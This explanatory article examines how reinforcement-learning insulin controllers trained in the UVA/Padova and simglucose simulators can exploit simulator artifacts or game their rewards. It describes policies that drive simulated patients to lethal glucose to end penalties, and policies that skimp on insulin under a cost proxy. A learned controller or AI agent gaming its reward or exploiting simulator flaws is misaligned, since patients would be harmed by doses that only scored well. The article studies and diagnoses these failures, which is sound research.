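# How reinforcement-learning insulin controllers can exploit gaps in glucose simulators

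## Insulin dosing, the UVA/Padova simulator and how controllers are trained on it

Type 1 diabetes is a chronic disease in which the body no longer makes insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. People with the disease must take insulin by injection or pump and work out the doses day and night. An artificial pancreas takes over part of that work by connecting a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every few minutes, to an insulin pump and a control algorithm that turns the readings into doses. Commercial systems mostly use one of two classical algorithms. PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control sets the dose from how far glucose is above a target, how much deviation has built up over time and how fast glucose is changing. Model predictive control forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and picks the dose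 with the best forecast. With either algorithm, the user usually still has to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrate content.

Reinforcement learning is a newer approach, still mostly confined to research. A program tries out doses, receives a numerical reward based on the glucose that follows, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it observes to an insulin dose, to collect more reward. Researchers can't run this trial and error on people, so they use simulated patients. Most use the UVA/Padova model, a set of differential equations for glucose, insulin and meal absorption from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. A policy that scores well in the simulator may dose insulin well, or it may have learned doses that work only because the equations are wrong or leave something out, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

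### Why insulin is hard to dose

Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels over years. Too much causes hypoglycemia, meaning blood glucose below 70 mg/dL. Severe hypoglycemia can kill within six hours, according to *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The usual measure of how well a treatment works is time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

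Basal insulin is the steady background supply, and a bolus is an extra dose for a meal or a high reading. The standard rule for a bolus is to divide the carbohydrate in the meal by one personal ratio and, if glucose is above target, add the excess divided by a second ratio. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) lists both ratios for 30 virtual patients. Adult 1 needs a unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, and a unit lowers this adult's glucose by about 36 mg/dL. Child 1 needs a unit for every 29 grams, and a unit lowers the child's glucose by about 103 mg/dL. By these figures, one unit too many would take the child from 150 mg/dL to about 47.

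Timing makes it worse. Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019), in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*, describe a different, smaller model in which the delay is easy to see. Insulin from the pump enters one compartment under the skin, drains into a second, and only then reaches the blood. Solve those two equations for a single dose D and the insulin arrives in the blood at the rate

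D · t · e^(−t/T) / T²

which is a hump that peaks T minutes after the injection and then tails off. Glucose from a meal arrives along a hump of the same shape, with a T of its own. But the meal's glucose has then done all it needs to do, while the insulin still has to build up its effect on the tissues and the liver, and the model delays each of these effects again. The sensor adds a lag too, because it measures the fluid under the skin and not the blood.

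So a controller that waits for glucose to rise is already late. It could compensate with a bigger dose, but that dose would keep lowering glucose after the meal has been absorbed. The pump can stop delivering insulin, and the person can eat sugar, but the pump can't remove the insulin already under the skin, which will still act.

### One step of the simulator

The 2008 UVA/Padova model describes a virtual patient at any moment with 13 numbers, each with its own differential equation. Three are for food in the stomach and gut, two for glucose in the blood and tissues, two for insulin still under the skin, two for insulin in the blood and liver, three for insulin's delayed effects, and one for the glucose that the sensor can reach. Virtual patients differ from one another in their parameters. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, a review of the sensor field, counts 36 physiological ones.

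Suppose the meal schedule gives the simulated patient a lunch with 60 grams of carbohydrate, and the pump delivers a dose of insulin under the skin. The simulator then runs its equations forward a few minutes. Food moves from the stomach to the gut and from there into the blood as glucose. The liver adds more glucose, though insulin reduces how much. Some tissues use glucose whether or not insulin is present, others take it up faster as insulin acts on them, and the kidneys excrete some when the level is high. The balance of these flows determines the new blood glucose level.

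The sensor model then takes the glucose under the skin, adds measurement error and outputs a reading. A reward function turns glucose into a score. The controller receives the reading and returns the next dose, and the loop repeats. Simulating a day takes under two seconds, according to the 2012 review *Diabetes Technology*.

Most reinforcement-learning work runs this loop in *simglucose*, an open-source Python program (Xie, 2018). It has the interface that reinforcement-learning libraries expect, so a program passes in a dose and gets back an observation, a reward and a flag showing whether the run has ended. By default, the observation is a single CGM reading and the reward is the drop in a glucose risk score since the previous step. Users can write a different reward and can swap the patient, sensor, pump and meal schedule, which are separate objects.

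### Three versions and a Python copy

The 2008 version came with 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. Its makers designed it for scenarios with a single meal.

Before the 2013 version, closed-loop trials in people had produced far more hypoglycemia than the simulator did, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) explain in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. In *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) therefore made insulin's effect grow once glucose falls below a threshold. They also added glucagon, the hormone the body uses to raise low glucose.

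The 2017 version covers a whole day. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) made glucose control vary between morning, noon and evening and reproduced the nighttime rise in glucose that many patients have.

Simglucose implements the 2008 version, with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. It lacks the 2013 revision, which the developers made because hypoglycemia was too rare in the simulator, and the daily variation added in 2017. It also does not simulate exercise, and its code has had errors of its own. The version history implies that a policy trained on simglucose learns from equations that produce too little hypoglycemia, but it does not show that any trained policy has exploited this flaw.

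Researchers stay with the oldest version mainly for convenience. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2024) explains that the proprietary simulator confines an algorithm to a block inside the engineering package Simulink, where modern machine-learning code does not fit easily. Resalat and colleagues also reported in 2019 that the 2013 version was no longer on sale. The commercial package has the same small number of patients as the Python copy, with 30 by default, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*.

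### What the FDA accepted

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical animal trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* also lists insulin analogues and glucose sensors. Papers in this field routinely call the simulator "FDA-approved", which overstates what the FDA did. The acceptance lets a team take a new control algorithm from simulation to a first human trial without testing it on animals. Patek, Bequette and colleagues (2009), in *In silico preclinical trials*, wrote guidelines for the simulation tests that should support a request to the FDA to begin such a trial.

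Acceptance of the simulator does not approve any controller or replace human trials. The 2012 review *Diabetes Technology* states that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in a patient, and that simulation serves to test extreme situations, check stability and weed out poor designs.

The FDA's acceptance also does not cover simglucose, which appeared about ten years later. Xie describes it as an implementation of the accepted simulator "for research purpose only". Some papers miss this distinction. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (2026) call simglucose itself FDA-approved and argue that results from it may count as equivalent to animal studies. That goes too far, because the FDA evaluated the universities' own software with its 300 virtual patients, and simglucose is someone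 else's reimplementation with 30.

A further gap follows from how training works, not from any FDA document. An error in the simulator may do little harm if engineers only use it to check a finished controller. But if a policy learns entirely from the simulator, over years of simulated time, any error that raises the score can shape the policy.

### The typical experiment

The work of Fox and colleagues is six years old, but its set-up is still a good example of how controllers are trained on the simulator. Every five minutes the policy receives the last four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses, 48 numbers of each. It receives no meal announcements and no time of day, so a meal shows up only as a rise in glucose that the recent insulin does not explain. Longer histories did not improve performance in this simulator, though Fox and colleagues warn that they might matter in a more realistic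 one or in real patients.

The network outputs the insulin dose for the next five minutes. Half of its output range means no insulin, and the top of the range is roughly a normal meal bolus for the patient. When Fox and colleagues removed the "no insulin" half for one virtual child, the share of runs that ended in catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) rose from zero to 6.6%.

The reward is the negative of the Magni risk, a function that penalizes low glucose more steeply than high:

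risk(b) = 10 · [3.35506 · ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

where b is blood glucose in mg/dL. (The paper prints the inner bracket differently, but only this form gives 70 and 280 mg/dL the same risk, as the authors intend.) The risk is zero near 139 mg/dL, and a reading of 50 costs about as much as a reading of 400. A discount factor of 0.99 per step halves the weight of later consequences roughly every six hours.

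Every reward is zero or negative, and a run ends when glucose reaches a lethal level, so a policy could improve its total reward by driving glucose to that level early. To discourage this, the authors added a penalty of 100,000 for runs that end that way. On a subset of six patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failure from 4.2% to 0.2%.

The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic. One network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow a dose. Another, the actor, learns to choose doses with high estimates, and a bonus for varied behavior keeps it exploring. Fox and colleagues trained separate policies for each of the 30 patients, each on about 16.5 years of simulated data. They used three training seeds per patient and tested every policy for 1,000 days, in 100 runs of ten days, for a total of 90,000 test days per method.

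Fox and colleagues also tuned the PID controller separately for each patient to minimize the same risk, which made the comparison fair in that respect. The table gives their medians.

| Controller | Meal announcements | Risk | Time in range | Below 70 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | no | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| Learned policy | no | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% |
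| Basal-bolus rule | yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% | 23.9% |
| PID plus meal boluses | yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
| Learned policy plus meal boluses | yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% |

Without meal announcements, the learned policy has a median risk of 6.50, about a quarter less than PID's 8.86. Nearly all of the reduction comes from less hypoglycemia. Time in range improves by one percentage point, and time above 180 rises slightly. The paper's abstract reports a larger cut in risk, nearly 50%, but that figure compares two controllers that do receive meal announcements, the learned policy with meal boluses (4.24) and the basal-bolus rule (8.34). Huang and colleagues combine two different results when they quote that figure and add that the method needs no carbohydrate estimates.

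The difference between 6.50 and 8.86 comes from test runs that used new random seeds for the meals and sensor noise, but not new patients or equations. Each policy controlled the same virtual patient it had trained on, with the same 13 equations and parameters, so it could have done well by learning either something true about insulin or a quirk of the simulator. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may not capture how patients vary or how one patient changes over time. In one respect the simulation is harsher than real life, because its patients never eat sugar to treat low blood glucose.

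The test was also stricter than most, and it revealed a problem that a shorter test would have missed. The policies' performance rose and fell during training. When the researchers used the last version of each policy, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. They reduced the rate to 0.07% by discarding every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in a validation run, then choosing the remaining version with the lowest risk. This is good practice, but the validation runs also came from the simulator.

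Six years later, researchers still test controllers in simglucose. In January 2026, Huang and colleagues combined a learned policy with model predictive control and rejected any dose predicted to push glucose below 54 mg/dL. They report 72.5% time in range for simglucose's virtual adults, about 2.5 percentage points above their baseline. At the 2026 AAAI conference, Basu and colleagues presented a method that starts a new patient's training from a glucose model of a similar patient. Their runs end as soon as glucose leaves the range of 70 to 200 mg/dL. On one virtual adult, the learned policy lasts 46 steps of nine minutes, or close to seven hours, compared with 23 steps for PID. They compared their glucose-forecasting model with records from one real patient, but tested the dosing policies only in simglucose, because records of one treatment do not show what another would have done.

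## Exploiting the simulator and exploiting the reward: how to tell them apart

A dosing policy can score well in training and still be bad for a patient for two reasons. The reward may poorly represent what the designers want, or the simulated patient may respond to insulin differently from a real one. Designers need different evidence to detect each fault, and they have to rewrite the reward to fix the first and the simulator's equations to fix the second.

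### Splitting the gap in two

Call the simulator S and the real world W. The proxy reward P is the one the agent trains on, and the true reward T expresses what the designers actually want. For a fixed policy, J(S,P) is the average total of P that the policy collects in S, and the other combinations work the same way. The designers see J(S,P), but what matters for the patient is J(W,T). The difference between them splits into two parts:

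J(S,P) − J(W,T) = [J(S,P) − J(S,T)] + [J(S,T) − J(W,T)]

This equation only adds and subtracts J(S,T), so it holds for any policy. The first bracket is the reward gap, the change in score when the true reward replaces the proxy in the same simulator. The second is the simulator gap, the change in score when real patients replace simulated ones under the same true reward. Suppose a policy scores 80 out of 100 on the proxy in simulation, 74 on the true reward in simulation and 65 on the true reward in patients. Of the 15 points it loses, 6 come from the reward gap and 9 from the simulator gap.

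The subtraction makes sense only if P and T share a scale, and often they don't: one may be in risk points and the other in dollars. One fix is to pick a reference controller, such as the basal-bolus rule, and express each reward as the number of standard deviations above or below that controller's average in the simulator. T must keep the same conversion in S and W. The reference controller then has a reward gap of zero by construction, though it can still have a simulator gap.

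To measure the reward gap, researchers can run the trained policy in the same simulator, S, and score it on T instead of the reward it was trained on. To measure the simulator gap, they can score the policy on T in both S and W and compare the results. Researchers rarely have W, so they usually have to substitute a second simulator, and the result then depends on how closely that simulator matches W.

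The two faults can also interact, and then the size of each gap depends on which one is changed first. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulation runs on. Although the word "bug" suggests a simulator problem, scoring these agents on game points should expose them even with the bug in place, because a plane that never moves passes no checkpoints. Fixing the bug and keeping the proxy would also reveal the exploit, since the agents would lose their high score.

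### Why training widens the simulator gap

Suppose the reward is exactly right, so that only the simulator can be wrong. Each policy's simulated score is then its real score plus an error e, and e is that policy's simulator gap. Let a be the policy that scores best in the simulator and b the one that would be best for patients. Since a scores at least as well as b in the simulator, it follows that

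e(a) − e(b) ≥ J(W,T) of b − J(W,T) of a ≥ 0

So the simulator's error favors a, the policy it ranks first, at least as much as it favors b, the policy that works best in real patients. The difference is at least as large as the benefit patients lose by getting a instead of b. The errors don't have to favor aggressive dosing in general for this to happen. Even if they average out to zero over all policies, the top-scoring policy will still tend to have a favorable error.

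The effect grows with the number of candidates. If ten equally good policies have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest scorer will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a thousand policies, the figure is about 3.2. If real quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average policy is error. Real training is messier because it adjusts one policy step by step and similar policies have similar errors, but each adjustment still follows the simulated score.

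More testing in the same simulator doesn't help, because it only makes the value of J(S,T) more precise. The term e comes from the simulator's equations, so it stays the same whatever random seed the test uses. Fox and colleagues chose each policy from up to 300 versions, one per round of training, which added another search over simulated scores.

The inequality only compares the winner's error with that of the best real policy, so the winner's simulated score may not be too high in absolute terms. A simulator can underrate every policy, and simglucose is harsh in one respect because its patients never eat sugar to treat low blood glucose.

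### Three causes of a simulator gap

A drop in score outside the simulator can come about in three ways, and they call for different names.

A policy exploits the simulator when it learns a pattern of doses that works in the simulator's equations but not in the body. Training reinforces the pattern because it raises the reward. For example, if every simulated breakfast arrived at seven, a policy could learn to give insulin shortly before seven because a meal would always follow. Part of its score would then depend on the fixed schedule, and the same insulin would be dangerous on a morning when a real person slept in.

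In the second case, the simulator leaves out a hazard. Simglucose doesn't simulate exercise, so a policy trained on it never encounters the fall in glucose during exercise and doesn't learn to prepare for it. The policy may dose well on quiet days and fail only when the person exercises.

The third is failure to generalize, in which the policy meets a situation unlike those it trained on and handles it badly, even if the equations are fine. In the simulator, Fox and colleagues took a policy trained on one virtual patient and tested it on others from the same age group without further training. Its median risk was 10.31, compared with 8.86 for PID controllers tuned to each patient, and fell to 6.83 after fine-tuning on the new patients. Only the patients' parameters changed, not the equations, so no simulator artifact can explain the poor initial results.

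A policy exploits the simulator when it gains from a benefit that real patients would not get, which is different from failing to generalize. Omitted hazards are harder to classify because guarding against a hazard lowers the score when the hazard is absent. A controller that allows for unannounced exercise, for example, has to keep glucose a little higher, so training in a simulator without exercise will tend to remove that margin. If it does, the policy's score depends partly on the absence of exercise, and that part counts as exploitation. If the policy would dose the same way on days without exercise even after training with exercise included, it gained nothing from the omission and was merely unprepared for it.

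An omitted hazard can be hard to separate from a false benefit, as the missing 2013 revision in simglucose shows. Without the revision's stronger insulin effect at low glucose, the simulator omits a hazard by making lows too mild. The mild lows also create a false benefit, because they make large doses look safer than they are. Both follow from the equations, but it would take an experiment to show whether a trained policy actually doses more aggressively because of them.

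### What would show that a policy depends on an artifact

Changing only the suspected artifact and checking whether the learned policy's score falls more than a reference controller's gives better evidence of simulator exploitation than testing the policy in a second simulator. If both scores fall equally, the new conditions may simply be harder. A worse score in a second simulator isn't enough to identify exploitation, because any of the three causes could produce it.

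The reference should be independent of the simulator. The PID controller of Fox and colleagues is unsuitable because they tuned it in the same simulator. Their basal-bolus rule is closer to independent, because they calculated its ratios from clinical rules of thumb. They divided 500 by a patient's total daily insulin to get the carbohydrate ratio, and 1,800 by the same total to get the correction factor. However, they note that these values performed better than the ones supplied with simglucose, so the simulator had some influence on this rule too.

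A second test is to train a new policy from scratch without the artifact. If the new policy doesn't show the suspicious dosing pattern, the artifact probably caused it. If so, strengthening or weakening the artifact should also strengthen or weaken the pattern.

Another approach is to plant an artifact in the simulator. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this for AI agents in general by adding known loopholes to existing test environments, so that a program can check whether an agent uses them. The method assumes that the original environment is free of bugs, and it doesn't suit complex environments that already have them. That is a problem for simglucose, in which users have reported several bugs.

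The same work warns that deliberate hacks can't always be distinguished from accidental ones. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weaker model may trigger a bug by chance. For insulin controllers, intent can be ignored. The network turns 96 numbers into a dose, and the patient's concern is whether its score depends on something false.

### Ending the run early

Simulated deaths are a borderline case, because the rule that ends a run belongs partly to the simulator and partly to the reward. Fox and colleagues end a run when glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 1,000 mg/dL. Their rewards are never positive, so ending a run also stops penalties from accumulating.

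A policy's incentive to kill the patient depends on how well it controls glucose. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a policy that keeps the patient alive indefinitely at an average risk of r loses 100·r points, or 650 points for a well-trained policy with an average risk of 6.5. Killing the patient also loses points, because glucose has to pass through levels with very high risk scores. If it falls from 100 mg/dL to 10 at 2 mg/dL per minute, the discounted risk along the way adds up to about 800 points. On these assumptions, a policy gains by killing the patient once the average risk of keeping the patient alive exceeds about 8. The well-trained policy does slightly better by keeping the patient alive. A policy that only matched the tuned PID controller, at 8.86, would gain a little from the death, and a half-trained policy with an average risk of 20 would avoid more than half of its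 losses.

Fox and colleagues' penalty of 100,000 points removes the incentive entirely, because it is nearly three times the most a controller could lose in the future. Between the two limits, risk peaks at about 359, just before the lower one, so that future loss is at most 35,900 points.

With the penalty, catastrophic failures fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. The remaining failures must be mistakes, since a policy could no longer gain reward from the simulated patient's death. The experiment can't show how much of the four-point drop came from removing that incentive, because a large penalty also teaches more caution to a policy that kills by accident.

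Another repair is to reward survival. When Fox and colleagues fine-tuned policies for new patients, they dropped the penalty and added 100 points to every reward, so that each step earned a positive reward as long as glucose was between about 33 and 620 mg/dL. The added constant matters only because death ends the run. If runs never ended, it would benefit all policies equally. These fine-tuned policies failed catastrophically in 0.22% of test runs, compared with 0.07% for policies trained from scratch with the penalty. But they also had a different starting point and much less training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which repair is better.

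*Example*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on safe reinforcement learning for diabetes, has the same structure. Its main reward is at most zero, which it reaches at 108 mg/dL, and a run stops if glucose goes below 36 or above 350 mg/dL. That reward function doesn't penalize stopping, so the designer has to discourage it some other way.

These deaths are best classified as reward gaming. The simulator correctly models the dose as lethal, as it would be for a real person. The flaw is in the reward, which stops penalizing the policy once the patient dies. Changing only the reward fixes this. Continuing the simulation after death would also fix it, but only because the policy would keep accumulating penalties.

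### Does simglucose's default reward encourage short runs?

A complaint about simglucose raises the same issue. Number 40 in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / jxx123/simglucose issues and pull requests* has the title "The reward function encourages short episodes", and the listing shows it as open. The default reward at each step is risk[t−1] − risk[t]. Over a run of n steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel:

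sum of rewards = risk[0] − risk[n]

Without discounting, only the first and last readings affect the total reward. A policy can't gain reward by swinging glucose up and down, but it also loses none for keeping glucose at 300 mg/dL for ten hours, provided that glucose comes back down before the run ends. A ten-minute run and a ten-day run earn the same total reward if they start and finish at the same risk, so the default reward favors neither short runs nor long ones.

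Most agents do discount, and this changes the result. With a discount factor γ per step, the total becomes

risk[0] − (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(t−1) · risk[t] − γ^(n−1) · risk[n]

where the sum runs from t = 1 to n − 1. Time spent at high risk now costs something, though with γ = 0.99 each step counts for only a hundredth of its risk. The last term is the interesting one. It equals exactly what the policy would pay if the patient stayed at the final risk level forever. Ending a run is thus equivalent to freezing the patient at the last reading, and it pays only if living on would be worse than that.

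So the complaint depends on where the run ends. Xie's documentation doesn't give the glucose limits. If the limits are close to lethal, the frozen reading is terrible and dying early never pays for a halfway competent policy. If they are mild, the complaint has a point. The usual clinical risk index is

10 · [1.509 · ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

where b is blood glucose in mg/dL, and it gives 70 and 180 mg/dL the same score, about 7.8. Suppose runs end at 70, as they do in the experiments of Basu and colleagues. A policy that can't keep glucose below 180 would then do better to push it down to 70 and finish. (Users have also reported errors in how simglucose calculates the index, which could shift these numbers.)

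The example of a custom reward in Xie's documentation behaves differently. It gives +1 when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, −1 above that range and −2 below it. Continuing the run increases the total reward as long as the average per step is positive. That average would be about +0.45 with the median times in each range that Fox and colleagues report for their learned policy. A policy early in training that leaves glucose high most of the day would average below zero and could gain by ending the run. This too is a fault in the reward, so a more accurate physiological model wouldn't fix it.

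### What the experiments on reward gaming measured

Pan and colleagues and a later group both studied reward gaming in the glucose-control environment of Fox and colleagues. Their results are sometimes easy to mistake for evidence about simulators.

Pan and colleagues trained policies to reduce a medical risk score that reflects the chance of acute hypoglycemia. They judged the policies by expected cost, because a poorer patient may prefer the cheapest treatment. This true reward combined $1,350 for each emergency visit with $0.32 for each unit of insulin. Across their four environments, they varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

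Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the treatment became more expensive overall. The true reward therefore fell as the proxy improved. The decline was gradual in the glucose task, but in four of the study's nine proxy tasks the policy's behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size.

At the paper's prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,219 units of insulin, or about 84 days' supply for Adult 1. The larger networks must have used more extra insulin than that for every visit they prevented. Fox and colleagues had warned that their reward could lead to excess insulin use because it leaves out the cost of insulin. But "reward hacking" is a strong term for a policy that makes patients safer and costs more. Many patients would call it an improvement, and whether it counts as reward hacking depends entirely on which reward one treats as the true one.

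In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles of cost and health, training policies on a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin and treating the patient's health as the true reward. They also defined reward hacking precisely. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy produces, and reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy.

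The next table gives the median true reward in thousands over five training runs, with values closer to zero being better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalized for unusual glucose levels and doses | −47.6 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, penalized for unusual doses only | −74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |

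Saving on insulin without restraint made the outcome about eight times worse than the base policy's. Most people would recognize this as reward gaming, so it is a more convincing case than the one in Pan and colleagues' paper.

One of the two penalties compares the new policy's doses with those the base policy would give in the same situation. A policy can keep this penalty small by giving slightly less insulin each time, but the shortfalls add up and glucose drifts far above the healthy range. The other penalty compares the situations the two policies end up in, so it also penalizes the drift. Training with it closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward. That result uses the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, which is hard to pick without access to the true reward.

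They also proved a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve:

[J(π,T) − J(base,T)] / σ_T ≥ (1/r) · ( [J(π,P) − J(base,P)] / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Here π is the new policy, r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and the σ's are the rewards' standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's combinations of state and dose depart from the base policy's. If the rewards correlate strongly, a policy can depart further before the guarantee fails.

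All the terms in this inequality refer to the same dynamics. If the simulator is wrong, the new policy will produce different glucose levels in patients than in the simulator, and the limit no longer applies to the patients' levels. Laidlaw and colleagues assign errors in the dynamics to a separate field, robust reinforcement learning.

The experiments also stay within the simulator. Pan and colleagues describe their procedure as training on the proxy and evaluating on the true reward, and they do both in the simulator, as do Laidlaw and colleagues. In the identity's terms, both groups measure J(S,P) and J(S,T) but never J(W,T), so they can find a reward gap of any size but cannot detect the simulator gap. Both also cite the wrong version of the UVA/Padova model for their environment, which is harmless in a study of reward gaming. They cite the paper on the 2013 version, but the environment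 runs on simglucose, which implements the 2008 version.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same glucose environment and the same two rewards, with the cost of insulin and hospital visits as the proxy and health risk as the true reward. Optimizing the proxy again produces policies that save money without minimizing the risk to the simulated patient.

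This matters most for the policy trained directly on the true reward, which has the best score in the table, −43.4. Laidlaw and colleagues treat that score as the upper limit of what is achievable. The policy's reward gap is zero by definition, but training also fitted it most closely to the simulator's model of health, so any mistake in that model was most likely to affect this policy. Someone would have to run it on different dynamics, with the reward unchanged, to find out how much of its score would remain.

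## Fixed and predictable meals

The UVA/Padova equations describe what happens to food after a person eats it, but not when or how much the person eats, so every experiment needs separate code to generate meals. In Fox and colleagues' notation, a meal schedule M gives the carbohydrate eaten at each time of day, and a glucose model G turns that carbohydrate and the insulin dose into the next glucose level. The policy trains on M and G together, so even if G were a perfect copy of the body, the policy could still learn doses that work only because of M, which is usually a few lines of code that a researcher wrote by hand.

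### How meals get into the simulator

Simglucose accepts meals as a list of times and sizes or from a random generator that takes a start time and a seed. Xie (2018), in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose*, gives an example list with 45 grams of carbohydrate at 7:00, 70 at noon, 15 at 16:00, 80 at 18:00 and 10 at 23:00. Users can also supply several lists, and the program picks one at random each time a run restarts.

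Fox and colleagues wrote their own generator. It estimates the energy a patient burns at rest, assumes that 45% of it comes from carbohydrate at 4 kilocalories per gram, and splits the resulting amount among three meals and three snacks. For an adult who burns 1,600 kilocalories, the averages are about 54 grams at breakfast, 64 at lunch, 76 at dinner and just under 8 per snack. Each main meal has a 95% chance of happening and each snack a 30% chance. Sizes vary with a standard deviation of 15%. Times vary with a standard deviation of an hour for meals and half an hour for snacks, within fixed limits. (A mistake in the code gave many patients the wrong age, which changed the energy estimate by at most 10%.)

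The simulated meals are still far more regular than real ones. About 72% of breakfasts come within an hour of 7:00, and none comes after 9:00. There are no meals between 23:00 and 5:00. One day in seven lacks at least one main meal, but skipping lunch never makes dinner bigger, because the program draws every meal independently. Weekends follow the same pattern as weekdays. The generator in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) uses the same time limits and probabilities for the main meals. Its average main-meal sizes of 45, 70 and 80 grams also match those in Xie's list.

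Other experiments don't vary the meals at all. *Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning using Fractional Dynamics* (Gupta, Yin and colleagues, 2021) simulated each patient for 36 hours, with meals of 50 grams at 9:00, 70 at 13:00, 90 at 17:30 and 25 at 20:00, then the same breakfast and lunch on the second day. Its method alternates between fitting a glucose model to the data so far and using that model to plan doses. Glucose stayed in range more as the number of iterations increased from 5 to 15. But each iteration repeats the same meals, so the improvement could come from a better model of the patient or from a better fit to this one meal schedule.

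Many protocols fall between fixed and random meals. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies meal sizes widely but keeps meal times within narrow windows. *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning* (2019) keeps meals within 15 minutes of a fixed time but skips two main meals a week. In *G2P2C*, Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues (2024) trained on random meals and tested on fixed ones.

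| Experiment | Time of lunch | Carbohydrate | Lunch missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 13:00 | 70 g | never |
| *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* | 12:30–13:30 | 60–140 g | never |
| *A dual mode adaptive basal-bolus advisor based on reinforcement learning* | 11:45–12:15 | 50–70 g | about 1 day in 10 |
| Hettiarachchi and colleagues, training | 12:00–14:00 | 70–100 g | 1 day in 20 |
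| Hettiarachchi and colleagues, testing | 13:00 | 80 g | never |
| Fox and colleagues | 10:00–14:00, mostly near 12:00 | depends on the patient | 1 day in 20 |

A better source for M would be records of what people eat. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses such records for the night, fitting one joint distribution to the size of the last meal of the day and the length of the fast that follows. This preserves any link between the two in the data, which a generator that draws each meal separately loses. But the fitted distribution can't produce a bigger meal or a longer fast than the records contain.

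The accuracy of meal records also depends on how well people count carbohydrate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) cites a study in which about 82% of participants overestimated the carbohydrate in common foods, by 40% on average. Meal sizes fitted to such estimates would be too large.

### The predictability experiment

Fox and colleagues expected a learned policy to benefit from regular meals more than a PID controller would, and they tested this on Adult 1. They removed the snacks, made every main meal certain to occur and served identical meals every day. They ran both controllers on three schedules, in which meal times had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 hours. Each result comes from 300 ten-day runs.

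| Controller | Median risk, 10 hours | Median risk, 0.1 hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 9.66 | 8.53 | −12% |
| Learned policy | 8.33 | 6.36 | −24% |

The paper's abstract attributes the whole 24% to the policy adapting to predictable meals, but the body gives two reasons why regular meals are easier: they are more predictable, and they overlap less, so a controller rarely has to handle lunch while breakfast is still being absorbed. PID can't learn a schedule, so its improvement of 1.13 points presumably comes from the reduced overlap. If overlap matters equally to both controllers, that leaves 0.84 points of the policy's improvement, about a tenth of its starting risk, to attribute to predictability. That assumption is doubtful, because a policy that gives large doses right after meals may do worse when two meals come close together. It would then gain more from spacing them out,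 even if it hadn't learned when meals occur.

The range of schedules was also narrower than the labels suggest. The generator keeps each main meal within a four-hour window, and the description of the experiment doesn't mention lifting that limit. With the limit in place, a nominal standard deviation of 10 hours spreads meals almost evenly over the window, so the actual standard deviation is about 69 minutes. It is about 53 minutes for the 1-hour setting and 6 minutes for the 0.1-hour setting. On the most irregular schedule, breakfast and lunch would be less than three hours apart on only one day in eight.

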